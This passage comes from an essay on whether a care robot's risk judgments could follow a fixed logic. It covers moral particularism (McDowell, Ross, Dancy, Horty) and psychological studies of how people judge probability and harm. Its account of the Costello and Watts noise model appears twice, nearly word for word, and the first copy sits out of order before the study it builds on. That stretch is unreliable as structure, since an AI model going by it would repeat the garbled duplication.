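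McDowell does not prove that such cases never run out. He mostly argues against one reason for thinking that a code must exist, namely that anybody who judges consistently must be following a rule. In an example he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he wrote or said up to 1000 rules this out, not even "I'm adding 2 each time". McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people won't do this. But in his view our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and a rule working mechanically inside the pupil would add nothing to it. If even arithmetic depends on such a sense, a nurse can judge consistently from one patient to the next without following a formula.

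That is a good answer to someone who thinks consistency requires a formula. But adding 2 does have a formula, so the example cannot show that kindness lacks one.

McDowell also denies that a good person applies a fixed ranking of her concerns to each case. She may miss a party to comfort a friend because the friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters that evening. He adds that some considerations can lose all their weight. When a situation calls for courage, a brave person does not see the danger as any reason to leave, whereas a calculation of expected harm would always give the danger some weight.

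### Ross's unranked duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, accepts general principles. He lists what he calls prima facie duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid injuring others. (Doing good and avoiding injury are also two of the three duties that Dyoub and Lisi give their care robot.) Keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, but whether the act is right also depends on everything else about it.

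Ross compares competing duties to forces acting on a body, which tends to move in the direction of each force, though its actual motion depends on them all. Physicists have a rule for adding forces, but Ross could find none for duties. He thinks that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to do good, and that promises weigh heavily. Beyond that, he relies on a considered sense of the particular case, which he admits is "highly fallible". A designer who agreed with him could list the reasons for and against asking the patient again, but could not settle in advance which reasons outweigh the others.

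Ross points out that his opponents are no better off. Someone who wants to produce as much good as possible must sometimes choose between knowledge and pleasure, and has only an opinion about which is the greater good.

### The same risk, chosen and imposed

In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thinks we should keep the promise, so the amount of good cannot be all that matters. A similar argument applies to risk.

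Suppose the patient skips a dose to avoid a mouth ulcer, knowing that this carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Suppose instead that the company that runs the robot secretly skips her dose to save the cost of a refill. The probability and the harm are the same in both cases, as they were with the patient and her neighbour earlier, but most people would accept her decision and condemn the company's.

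If the verdict V depended only on the probability p and the harm h, there would be a function f such that

V = f(p, h).

A function gives one output for each set of inputs. Here the inputs are the same but the verdicts differ, so no such function exists. This holds whether f multiplies its inputs, takes the smaller or compares them with a threshold, so the argument applies equally to Boolean logic, probability and fuzzy logic.

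One could reply that the company does more harm, because secret risks destroy trust. Ross faced the same reply about promises. His critics said that keeping a promise increases people's general confidence in one another and breaking it reduces that confidence. He then supposed that breaking the promise does enough extra good to slightly outweigh both effects, and thought we should still keep it. He also asked whether a promise between two dying men, alone together, would lapse because nobody else could ever lose confidence. Likewise, if nobody ever discovers the missed dose, nobody's trust suffers, yet the company has still wronged the patient. Someone who cares only about total harm can reject that verdict, but anyone who accepts it needs another input.

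### Does the list end?

A defender of formulas can add consent as a variable c, so that V = f(p, h, c). The formula can then give different verdicts for the patient and the company. The critic next looks for two cases with the same p, h and c that still deserve different verdicts, and each time she finds a pair, the defender adds another variable.

| Inputs so far | Two cases with the same inputs | New variable |
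|---|---|---|
| Probability, harm | A patient skips her own dose; a company skips it to save money | Consent |
| The above and consent | A doctor runs a risk with an unconscious patient to treat her; he runs it to collect data for other patients | Who benefits |
| The above and benefit | Wards take turns to lend a nurse to the emergency department; the same ward lends one every night | Fairness |
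| The above and fairness | A carer spills water and leaves it on the floor; a visitor who did not spill it leaves it there | Who is responsible |

The variables already on the list also need refining. For example, it is unclear whether a patient has consented if she agrees only after the robot has asked her twelve times. A defender of a fixed logic could measure consent by degrees, but would then have to specify how much each repeated request reduces it.

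So far, each variable has counted in a constant direction; consent, for example, makes a risk more acceptable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy denies that we can rely on this. The version of particularism he thinks most defensible holds that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles. He supports it with the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all. For example, if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that it is blue.

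Similarly, a patient's agitation tends to count against asking her again, but it counts in favour of asking if the missed dose caused it. Even her consent to a risk can count against allowing it, for instance if she agrees because she hopes it will kill her.

Some reasons may not behave this way. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that causing suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against an act. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, reports Dancy's example of having to hurt his daughter to remove a pin from her heel. Dancy holds that the pain does not count against removing the pin. But he would have preferred a painless method, which suggests that the pain did count and that removing the pin mattered more. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weaker view, on which only some considerations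 can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

Holism also does not imply that a formula is impossible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains. Let a be 1 if the patient is agitated and 0 if she is not, and let w be 1 if the missed dose caused her agitation and 0 if it did not. The formula

a × (2w − 1)

gives +1 when her agitation is a reason to ask again, −1 when it is a reason to leave her alone, and 0 when she is calm. The formula stays fixed while the reason changes sides. Holism therefore rules out giving agitation a constant weight of its own, but allows rules that look at several features together.

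Dancy's stronger point is that the conditions keep multiplying. A promise is a reason to act unless what you promised is immoral, or somebody forced you to promise, and so on with "no obvious stopping point". He adds that even a complete list would not itself be a reason to keep the promise, because a condition such as the absence of force only allows the promise to count as one. This is a fair distinction, but a list that guaranteed the right verdict would be enough for a hospital, even if some items on it were not reasons.

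The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists undermine their own talk of reasons. They say that agitation "counts in favour" of asking again, but also that no finite rule leads from all the reasons in a case to the verdict. Without such a rule, it is hard to say what "counts in favour" means.

### Why there might be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the best-known argument that the list does end in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter first published in 2000. They accept that new facts can reverse a verdict more than once. For example, we may think someone did wrong by breaking a promise, change our minds when we learn that this saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

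They argue that the acts we call right must nevertheless share a pattern. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new acts and mostly understand one another. If right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, the examples wouldn't help anyone judge a new case, and nobody could learn the word.

McDowell had already raised a difficulty for this kind of argument. A child hears about a few cases, with some explanation of why each act was right, and goes on to judge new ones. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be even more remarkable if the child had extracted, from so little teaching, a universal formula that no adult can state. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also finds that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling argument that such a pattern exists.

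But people do follow rules they can't state. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge note that we can "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules. They argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons and a finite number of others could enable or defeat those reasons. Critics reply that we know a great deal in other fields without such principles, and that wise people may fail when circumstances are completely new.

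The argument from learning makes it plausible that judgments about familiar kinds of case follow a pattern. But a robot's designer can use the pattern only if somebody can write it down, and it may be too long or too subtle for that.

### Default logic

John Horty, a philosopher and logician, answered Dancy with a formal model in 2007. It uses defaults, which work much like the defeasible rules with priorities described earlier, but it also allows defaults about other defaults. A fact is a reason for a conclusion if it triggers a default that leads there and nothing has excluded that default. For the agitated patient, a designer could write:

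- Default 1: if she is agitated, do not ask again.
- Default 2: if she is agitated because she missed a dose, ask again.
- Default 3: if she is agitated because she missed a dose, exclude default 1.

If the robot knows only that she is agitated, it can apply only default 1, and it leaves her alone. If it then learns that the missed dose caused her agitation, default 3 excludes default 1, so her agitation no longer counts against asking, and the robot applies default 2 and asks. The designer could have got the same action by dropping default 3 and ranking default 2 above default 1. But her agitation would then have remained an outweighed reason against asking, whereas Dancy claims that it stops being a reason against asking.

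The conclusion of a default can also be that one default outranks another in the present circumstances, so the ranking can vary from case to case, as Ross thought it must. Horty's model therefore shows that a fixed logic can represent reasons that change sides or strength, but it does not supply the defaults.

With defaults, a program treats a case as normal unless it can prove the case is exceptional, so it doesn't need a complete list of exceptions. In *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008) give a small example, a program that counts a harmful act as wrong unless the act is a reaction with an acceptable motive. The excuse fails if the reaction is out of proportion. The program excuses an agent who injures an attacker, but not one who injures somebody over an insult.

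Although Lanzarone and Gobbo describe the insult case as an exception to an exception, their program never checks whether the reaction was proportionate, because they listed no acceptable motive for reacting to an insult. Its verdict is sensible here, but for the same reason it would condemn anyone whose good excuse they had not thought of. They themselves expect part of ethics to resist computation.

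In 2002 Richard Holton proposed adding the words "that's it" to each principle to cover its missing exceptions. The principle about lying becomes "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle, given the facts, overrides this one. His *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logic for legal rules that bind even though nobody can list all their exceptions. The principle about lying could well be true as he states it, but to apply it a robot would already have to know that nothing else about the case matters.

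### Fitting old verdicts and predicting new ones

Both sides sometimes fail to distinguish the claim that some formula matches all the verdicts people have given so far from the claim that a formula chosen now will give the right verdict on cases nobody has yet seen.

The claim about past verdicts is almost trivial. If no two cases have the same description, a table that lists each case with its verdict already matches them all. Numbers work in the same way. The formula 2n gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10. The formula

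2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

also begins 2, 4, 6, 8, because the added product is 0 for the first four values of n, but its fifth value is 34. Multiplying the product by a suitable number makes the fifth value anything one likes.

A formula fails to fit our past judgments only when two cases have the same inputs and different verdicts, as with the chosen and the imposed risk. Two real cases always differ in some respect, so the defender can always add a variable that separates them. The critic is therefore wrong if she means that no formula could match our past judgments. But matching them by adding variables gives no reason to trust the formula on the next case.

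Most philosophers on both sides of this debate accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A list pairing every possible situation with its moral verdict would therefore never contradict itself. But both sides generally agree that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and would not explain any of the verdicts.

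Past cases alone also cannot show which formula to extend. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* discusses Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, which illustrates this problem. An emerald is "grue" if it is observed and green, or unobserved and blue. Every observed emerald is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for every unobserved emerald.

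If no twin has yet refused her medicine, the rules "accept an informed refusal" and "accept an informed refusal unless the patient is a twin" both fit the hospital's records perfectly. Nobody would choose the second, because being a twin has no bearing on whether a patient may refuse. The designer has to make this moral judgment about which differences between patients matter before she can learn anything from the records.

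In a fair test, the designer would fix the formula first, then apply it to cases that played no part in building it and compare its answers with those of experienced nurses who have not seen the formula's answers. If the designer changes the formula after a failure, the new version needs new cases. Passing such a test would not refute McDowell, whose claim covers every situation that may arise in life, but a robot that hands out tablets needs a formula for a much narrower range of cases. Even that formula might work well for years and then fail when a patient refuses her noon dose because she has begun a religious fast, though she would gladly take it after sunset.

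## How people judge likelihood and harm

Comparing a formula's answers with those of experienced nurses would test only that formula. Psychologists have usually tested many formulas at once by finding a rule that all of them satisfy and checking whether people's judgments satisfy it too. These tests are evidence about how people judge, not how they should judge, since a norm can be correct even if most people break it.

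### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known of these tests in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second.

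Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller violates additivity. The chance that she is a bank teller is the chance that she is a feminist bank teller plus the chance that she is a bank teller who is not a feminist, so it cannot be smaller than either.

Fuzzy logic does no better. Suppose a student rates "bank teller" at 0.1, "feminist" at 0.8 and the two together at 0.3. The minimum rule gives 0.1 for the compound, multiplication gives 0.08 and Łukasiewicz's rule gives 0. No standard fuzzy "and" can give "A and B" a higher degree than A. If B is completely true, "A and B" has exactly the degree of A, and making B less true can never raise that degree.

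Medical training does not prevent the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists about a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung. In about nine out of ten answers, the doctors rated partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis. Unlike paralysis, shortness of breath is typical of such a clot.

Perhaps the students took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins describes a version of the experiment that avoids this problem. Each of 86 people ranked five statements about Linda by probability. They saw either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller", not both, so they were not prompted to contrast the two. The mean rank was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

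The form of the question matters more. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Some psychologists concluded that people reason well about counts and badly about percentages, or that people had misread "and" (inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups). Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested these explanations together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. A team repeated their experiment with 1,032 people in 2021. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the effect appeared again for Linda, and the ambiguity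 of "and" did not explain it, but there was no effect for a second character, James. People therefore don't always break the rule, but a logic that rules out the answer about Linda can't describe how they judge her.

Nobody has settled why people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how well a statement fits the description and report that as its probability. Katya Tentori and her colleagues proposed instead that the error depends on how strongly the description supports the added detail. In one of their examples, a woman has a degree in violin performance. People are more prone to the error with "she is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" than with "she is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella", although nearly everyone owns an umbrella. But music lessons are also more relevant to what the questioner has just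 said, and *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) points out that these experiments did not separate support from relevance. Marshall and Meins (2025), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, returned to Tversky and Kahneman's explanation in three further studies.

Imagine that a nurse judges how often patients like this one relapse by recalling past cases, and that she misreads each case with probability d. If a proportion p of them relapsed, the proportion she counts is on average

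p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

If the chance of misreading a case, d, is 0.1, a true probability of 5 per cent gives an average estimate of 14 per cent, and a true 95 per cent gives 86 per cent. Estimates also vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose 5 per cent of patients relapsed, and 4 per cent relapsed and had a fall. The average estimates would be 14 and 13.2 per cent, close enough that a few misread cases can make a relapse with a fall seem more likely than a relapse.

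That happens less than half the time, so it can't explain why 85 per cent of students got the Linda problem wrong. Costello and Watts therefore allowed for more noise in judgments of compound events. If she misreads "relapsed and had a fall" with probability 0.15, her average estimate for it rises to 17.8 per cent, above the 14 per cent for relapse.

The model also predicts that noise should cancel out when certain estimates are combined. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always 0. Noise adds d to each of the four estimates, but two are added and two subtracted, so the sum should still average 0. (If compounds carry extra noise, it cancels exactly only when the chances of A and B add up to 1.) When Costello and Watts asked students about the weather again, individual estimates broke the rules as often as before, but this sum averaged close to 0. If they are right,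 people's stated likelihoods are not probabilities, but what people are trying to count does obey the axioms of probability. A fuzzy logician can't defend min in the same way. The sum is also 0 when min is used for "and" and max for "or", but this is because the min and max of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, not because of noise, and the same identity holds in probability.

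### Rain and thunder

Tversky and Kahneman wrote Linda's description to mislead readers. In *A Unified Account of Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, Costello (2005) asked about the weather in Ireland, using questions that weren't designed to mislead. His 16 participants rated how likely 24 kinds of weather were to occur many times in a year. They also rated 12 pairs, each joined once by "and" and once by "or".

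| Rating of the compound | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Below both parts | 59% | 18% |
| Between the two | 20% | 38% |
| Above both parts | 18% | 39% |
| All three equal | 3% | 5% |

In 38 per cent of the answers, people rated an "and" statement above at least one of its parts, which breaks both probability and the min rule. In 56 per cent, they rated an "or" statement below at least one of its parts, which breaks both probability and the max rule. Averaging the two parts doesn't fit either, because an average always lies between them.

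Costello suggested that people multiply the likelihoods of the parts, but start from ratings that are slightly too high. Suppose someone puts rain at 0.95 and thunder at 0.4, and adds 0.1 to each. Rain and thunder together then get 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, more than the 0.5 for thunder alone. This model gave the majority's answer for 16 of the 17 compounds that had one. However, nine of those were "and" compounds that most people had judged less likely than either part, as ordinary multiplication predicts. The model also allows likelihoods above 1, such as the 1.05 here, which are hard to make sense of.

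In 2014 Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and adds random noise. Imagine that a nurse judges how often patients like this one relapse by recalling past cases, and that she misreads each case with probability d. If a proportion p of them relapsed, the proportion she counts is on average

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d at 0.1, she estimates a true 5 per cent as 14 per cent on average, and a true 95 per cent as 86. Her estimates also vary from one occasion to the next. If 5 per cent relapsed and 4 per cent both relapsed and had a fall, her average estimates are 14 and 13.2 per cent. These are so close that a few misread cases can lead her to judge a relapse with a fall more likely than a relapse.

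That should happen less than half the time, too rarely to explain the 85 per cent who got the Linda problem wrong. Costello and Watts therefore allowed for more noise in judgments of compound events. If the nurse misreads "relapsed and had a fall" with probability 0.15, her average estimate for it rises to 17.8 per cent, above the 14 per cent for relapse.

They also tested a less obvious prediction about the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is always 0 in probability theory. Noise adds d to each of the four estimates, so it should cancel out when two are added and two subtracted. If the compounds (A and B, A or B) carry extra noise, it cancels exactly only if the chances of A and B add up to 1. When they asked students about the weather, individual estimates often broke the rules of probability, but this sum averaged close to 0. If they are right, people state likelihoods that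 break the axioms, based on counts that obey them.

The sum does not favour probability over fuzzy logic, though. The smaller and larger of two numbers have the same total as the two numbers, so the sum would also average 0 if people used min and max with some noise. The earlier ratings are better evidence. Min gives an "and" compound the same likelihood as its less likely part, so noise should push the compound below that part about half the time at most. Yet most of Costello's participants rated nine of the twelve "and" compounds, such as sleet and sunshine, below both parts.

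### Good examples and the order of questions

A fuzzy logician could reply that people were really judging how well each statement fits Linda, and that fit is a matter of degree. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85 per cent ranked feminist bank tellers above bank tellers, which is not a mistake when the question is about resemblance.

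But min also predicts judgments of resemblance poorly. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. James Hampton found people who denied that chess is a sport but accepted it as a "sport which is a game". Psychologists who explain such answers by graded typicality therefore combine features instead of degrees. A feminist bank teller matches Linda in her politics, which makes up for the mismatch in her job. A program would need the meanings of the words to work this out, because the two degrees alone are not enough.

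A third explanation borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that anything quantum happens in the brain. Jerome Busemeyer and his colleagues represent what a person believes about Linda by a direction in space and each possible answer by another direction. The probability of "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between them, and saying yes turns the person's state to the direction of that answer. Suppose "bank teller" lies at 0 degrees, "feminist" at 45 and Linda at 80. Then

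P(teller) = cos² 80° ≈ 0.03,

P(feminist, then teller) = cos² 35° × cos² 45° ≈ 0.34.

Thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. In the reverse order, the compound has a probability of only about 0.015, so "A and B" no longer means the same as "B and A", although all three fixed logics assume that it does.

The order of questions affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll of about 1,000 Americans, 50 per cent called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57 per cent did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. In the quantum model, the proportion of people who answer the two questions differently should be the same in both orders, even though the proportion who say yes to each question changes. Zheng Wang and her colleagues found in 2014 that this held closely across 70 national surveys, which is impressive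 because the prediction has no adjustable parameters.

A defender of ordinary probability can say that the first question changes what people are thinking about, so the two groups are no longer answering on the same evidence. Costello's weather ratings are also hard to explain with the quantum model. Under that model, an "and" statement can be rated above its less likely part but never above the part that comes first in the calculation, and 18 per cent of his "and" ratings were above those for both parts.

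### What people mean by "likely"

The best evidence for fuzzy logic comes from the words people use for likelihood. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, with several colleagues, measured membership functions instead of assuming them. A membership function gives the degree to which a word such as "likely" applies to each probability. The researchers showed people pairs of spinners, each with a sector whose size gave the probability, and asked which spinner the word described better and by how much. From many such comparisons, they worked out a separate function for each person.

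Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that most of the resulting curves rise to a single peak and then fall, and that most are wide. When the researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could mean, the typical range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 for "possible". Only a few expressions, such as "toss-up", had a narrow meaning.

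It matters that each curve belongs to one person. Borel proposed representing a vague word by the proportion of speakers who apply it. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, object that curves pooled from many people may show error or disagreement instead of vagueness. A curve that one person reproduces on separate occasions cannot come from disagreement between people. In one experiment, 20 people described each of 11 spinners six times. In about half the cases, the probabilities to which one person applied the same phrase varied more than the phrase's use varied between people.

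The curves also predict behaviour in tasks other than those used to measure them. In one experiment, people saw two expressions, either words or numbers, and had to say quickly which meant the larger probability. A model of their response times that included the measured curves performed 70 per cent better than one without them. In another experiment, people bid for lotteries whose chances a forecaster had described in words, and their bids mostly fitted their own curves.

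This strongly supports one part of the fuzzy view, that a word can apply to a number by degrees. The word still describes a probability, so this does not count against probability. A nurse who calls a relapse "unlikely" is uncertain whether the patient will relapse and vague about how uncertain she is, so describing her judgment takes both a probability scale and a membership function.

A designer who wanted to give the robot a curve for a word like "unlikely" would have to choose whose curve to use. The 20 people in the spinner experiment used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. People's curves for the same word also differ in shape. In one study, 67 per cent of the curves for "unlikely" peaked somewhere above 0, while 25 per cent kept falling from 0. For the people with falling curves, an outcome is a better example of "unlikely" the closer it is to impossible. Listeners also take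 a forecaster's words to mean a probability closer to 50 per cent than the forecaster intended.

The probability a person attaches to a phrase also depends on the subject. People take "probable" to mean a higher chance when it describes snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. In a study of medical cases, people on average took the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the outcome was more severe, but in another study cancer patients read the phrases similarly for death and for illness. If the first result holds, a robot that multiplies a word's probability by the harm may count part of the harm twice. Context can also increase disagreement between people. Political forecasters who translated 14 phrases into numbers disagreed more when the phrases appeared in their organisation's own reports than when they appeared alone.

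### From a word to an action

Somebody who has to act on a vague word must settle on a number. Wallsten and Budescu propose that people ignore every probability whose membership is below some threshold, then pick one of the rest at random, favouring those with higher membership. Suppose a nurse's curve for "unlikely" gives these degrees:

| Chance of relapse | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
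| Degree of "unlikely" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only 10 and 20 per cent remain, and she acts on 10 per cent five times in nine and on 20 per cent four times in nine. If she phones a doctor whenever the risk is above 15 per cent, she will sometimes phone and sometimes not in response to the same word. The centroid that *ff4ERA* uses would give the same number every time. The proposal fits data on repeated choices between lotteries, but it needs more testing, according to the paper that proposes it.

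They say the same about their account of how people combine two phrases, though the evidence so far goes against fuzzy logic. Suppose one doctor says that a relapse is "doubtful" and another that it is "likely", and that a 50 per cent chance counts as "doubtful" to degree 0.2 and "likely" to degree 0.4. Any fuzzy "and" gives the pair a degree of at most 0.2, whereas an average gives 0.3. Two experiments measured curves for single phrases and for pairs. The results ruled out every fuzzy rule and favoured averaging, although people averaged in different ways. But a person who reconciles two advisers may not be joining their statements with "and". A fuzzy logician can accept averaging for that task, but then has to specify which tasks call for which rule.

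Some researchers have claimed that words also make people more accurate. In *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, Zimmer (2013) describes how 24 bank clerks predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. Twelve gave percentages and twelve spoke as they would to a client. Those who spoke as they would to a client did better, and also drew on non-numerical facts, such as the stability of the German government. In a separate task, people who updated their opinions in words came close to what probability theory recommends. Wallsten, Budescu and their colleagues repeated the updating task, but had each participant use both words and numbers, and found the two about equally accurate.

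Whether people prefer words or numbers for uncertainty depends on whether they are expressing it or receiving it. In a survey of 442 students, 65 per cent preferred to express uncertainty in words, and 70 per cent initially preferred to receive it in numbers. For example, a nurse may well want to say "unlikely" to a patient who would like a percentage.

### Fixing the meanings by decree

An institution could try to remove all this variation by defining the words, as the US National Weather Service did for rain. The only term its forecasters could use for a 10 or 20 per cent chance of rain was "slight chance". For 30 to 50 per cent it was "chance", and for 60 or 70 per cent it was "likely". Wallsten and two colleagues asked forecasters who used this scale what "chance" meant in medical examples. On average, the forecasters took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained to mean 39 per cent,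 and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18 per cent, which for rain would have been a "slight chance". Budescu and Wallsten conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. In 2014, Budescu and his colleagues reported giving sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. Readers took the probability phrases to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

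European guidance calls a side effect of a medicine "common" if it affects between 1 and 10 per cent of patients and "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told heart patients about two side effects of a cholesterol drug. Patients who read that constipation was "common" estimated their risk at 34 per cent on average, and those who read that pancreatitis was "rare" estimated theirs at 18 per cent. Patients given the actual figures, 2.5 and 0.04 per cent, estimated about 8 and 2 per cent on average, which was much closer but still too high. Someone who refuses a tablet after reading that a side effect is "common" may be acting on an estimate more than ten times the real risk.

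### Certain gains and certain losses

To judge expected harm, people need good probabilities and must combine them consistently with harms. Allais's gambles suggested that people do not combine them consistently. Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with simpler gambles. Of 95 people, 80 per cent preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

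The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If u is utility and winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice means u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by four contradicts the first. So no utilities fit the majority's choices, and the descriptive claim that people maximise expected utility fails. Neither Boolean nor fuzzy logic predicts choices between such gambles without an added rule for choosing.

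For losses, most people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that a team later put the original questions, with updated amounts, to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions.

### A one per cent chance of a shock

Losing money is easier to measure than most harms. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that carried a risk of either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. The table gives the median amounts that people would pay to avoid the risk.

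| Harm | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance became 99 times as high, the price became 18 times as high for the money but less than doubled for the shock. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99 per cent chance of a shock, then, judging by expected harm, avoiding a 1 per cent chance is worth about 10 cents.

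The prices in the table are also a problem for fuzzy logic. They imply that the shock is the worse prospect at 1 per cent, but that the loss of money is worse at 99 per cent. Suppose a rule gives each harm a fixed size and, at any given probability, never rates a prospect as better because its harm is greater. That rule can't produce all four prices, because the shock would have to be the greater harm at 1 per cent and the lesser harm at 99 per cent. This excludes both multiplying probability by harm and taking the smaller of "likely" and "severe", whatever membership functions are used.

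That argument treats the medians as one person's judgments, but different people answered for each cell, and nobody paid any money or received a shock. In another experiment in the same article, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35 per cent when the prize was certain and by 70 per cent when the chance of getting it was only 1 per cent. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists a 2018 replication of this experiment as failed. With 7,218 participants, 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication did not include the shock, so the table is still based on a single small experiment.

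In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when they have strong feelings about an outcome, to focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They offered more when the risk was ten times larger, but much less than ten times as much. They also offered more when the cancer was described as gruesome. Sunstein argued that governments should not regulate small risks merely because people can picture them vividly, and should respond to unjustified fear by informing people.

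Whether the people who offered $7 made a mistake depends on what they were paying for. If they were paying only to avoid the shock, they offered far too much. But someone waiting for a possible shock may be frightened for an hour whether the chance is 1 or 99 per cent, and $7 might be a sensible price for a calm hour. Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm. A nurse who counts only the patient's chance of relapse would leave out that harm.

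### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Harm can also grow without people's concern growing much. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups of people what their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

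If each bird's death counts as the same harm, the third group should value the protection far more than the first. A fuzzy rule can easily fit the result. If 2,000 dead birds already count as "many" to degree 1, so do 200,000, just as seven-day and 70-day hospital stays were both completely severe on the earlier scale. But the rule then makes the two disasters equally bad, and hardly anybody who saw both numbers side by side would agree.

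Critics of the survey noted that it also described the birds as a percentage of the population. The three groups read "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent", which all sound small. In similar surveys, people have often paid more to protect more. Respondents may also have treated the question as a request for a donation, and a person who gives $80 to a bird charity need not think that each bird is worth a fixed sum.

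### Harms that people will not trade

In 2007, Marc Hauser and his colleagues asked thousands of people about two ways to save five people from a runaway train, each of which would kill one person. 89 per cent said it was permissible to turn the train onto another track, and 11 per cent said it was permissible to push a man in front of it. A replication with 6,842 people in 2018 found 71 and 17 per cent. The outcome is the same in both cases, so these verdicts cannot depend on the probability and size of the harm alone. Unlike the philosophers' argument about chosen and imposed risks, which relied on what most people would say, these studies counted people's answers.

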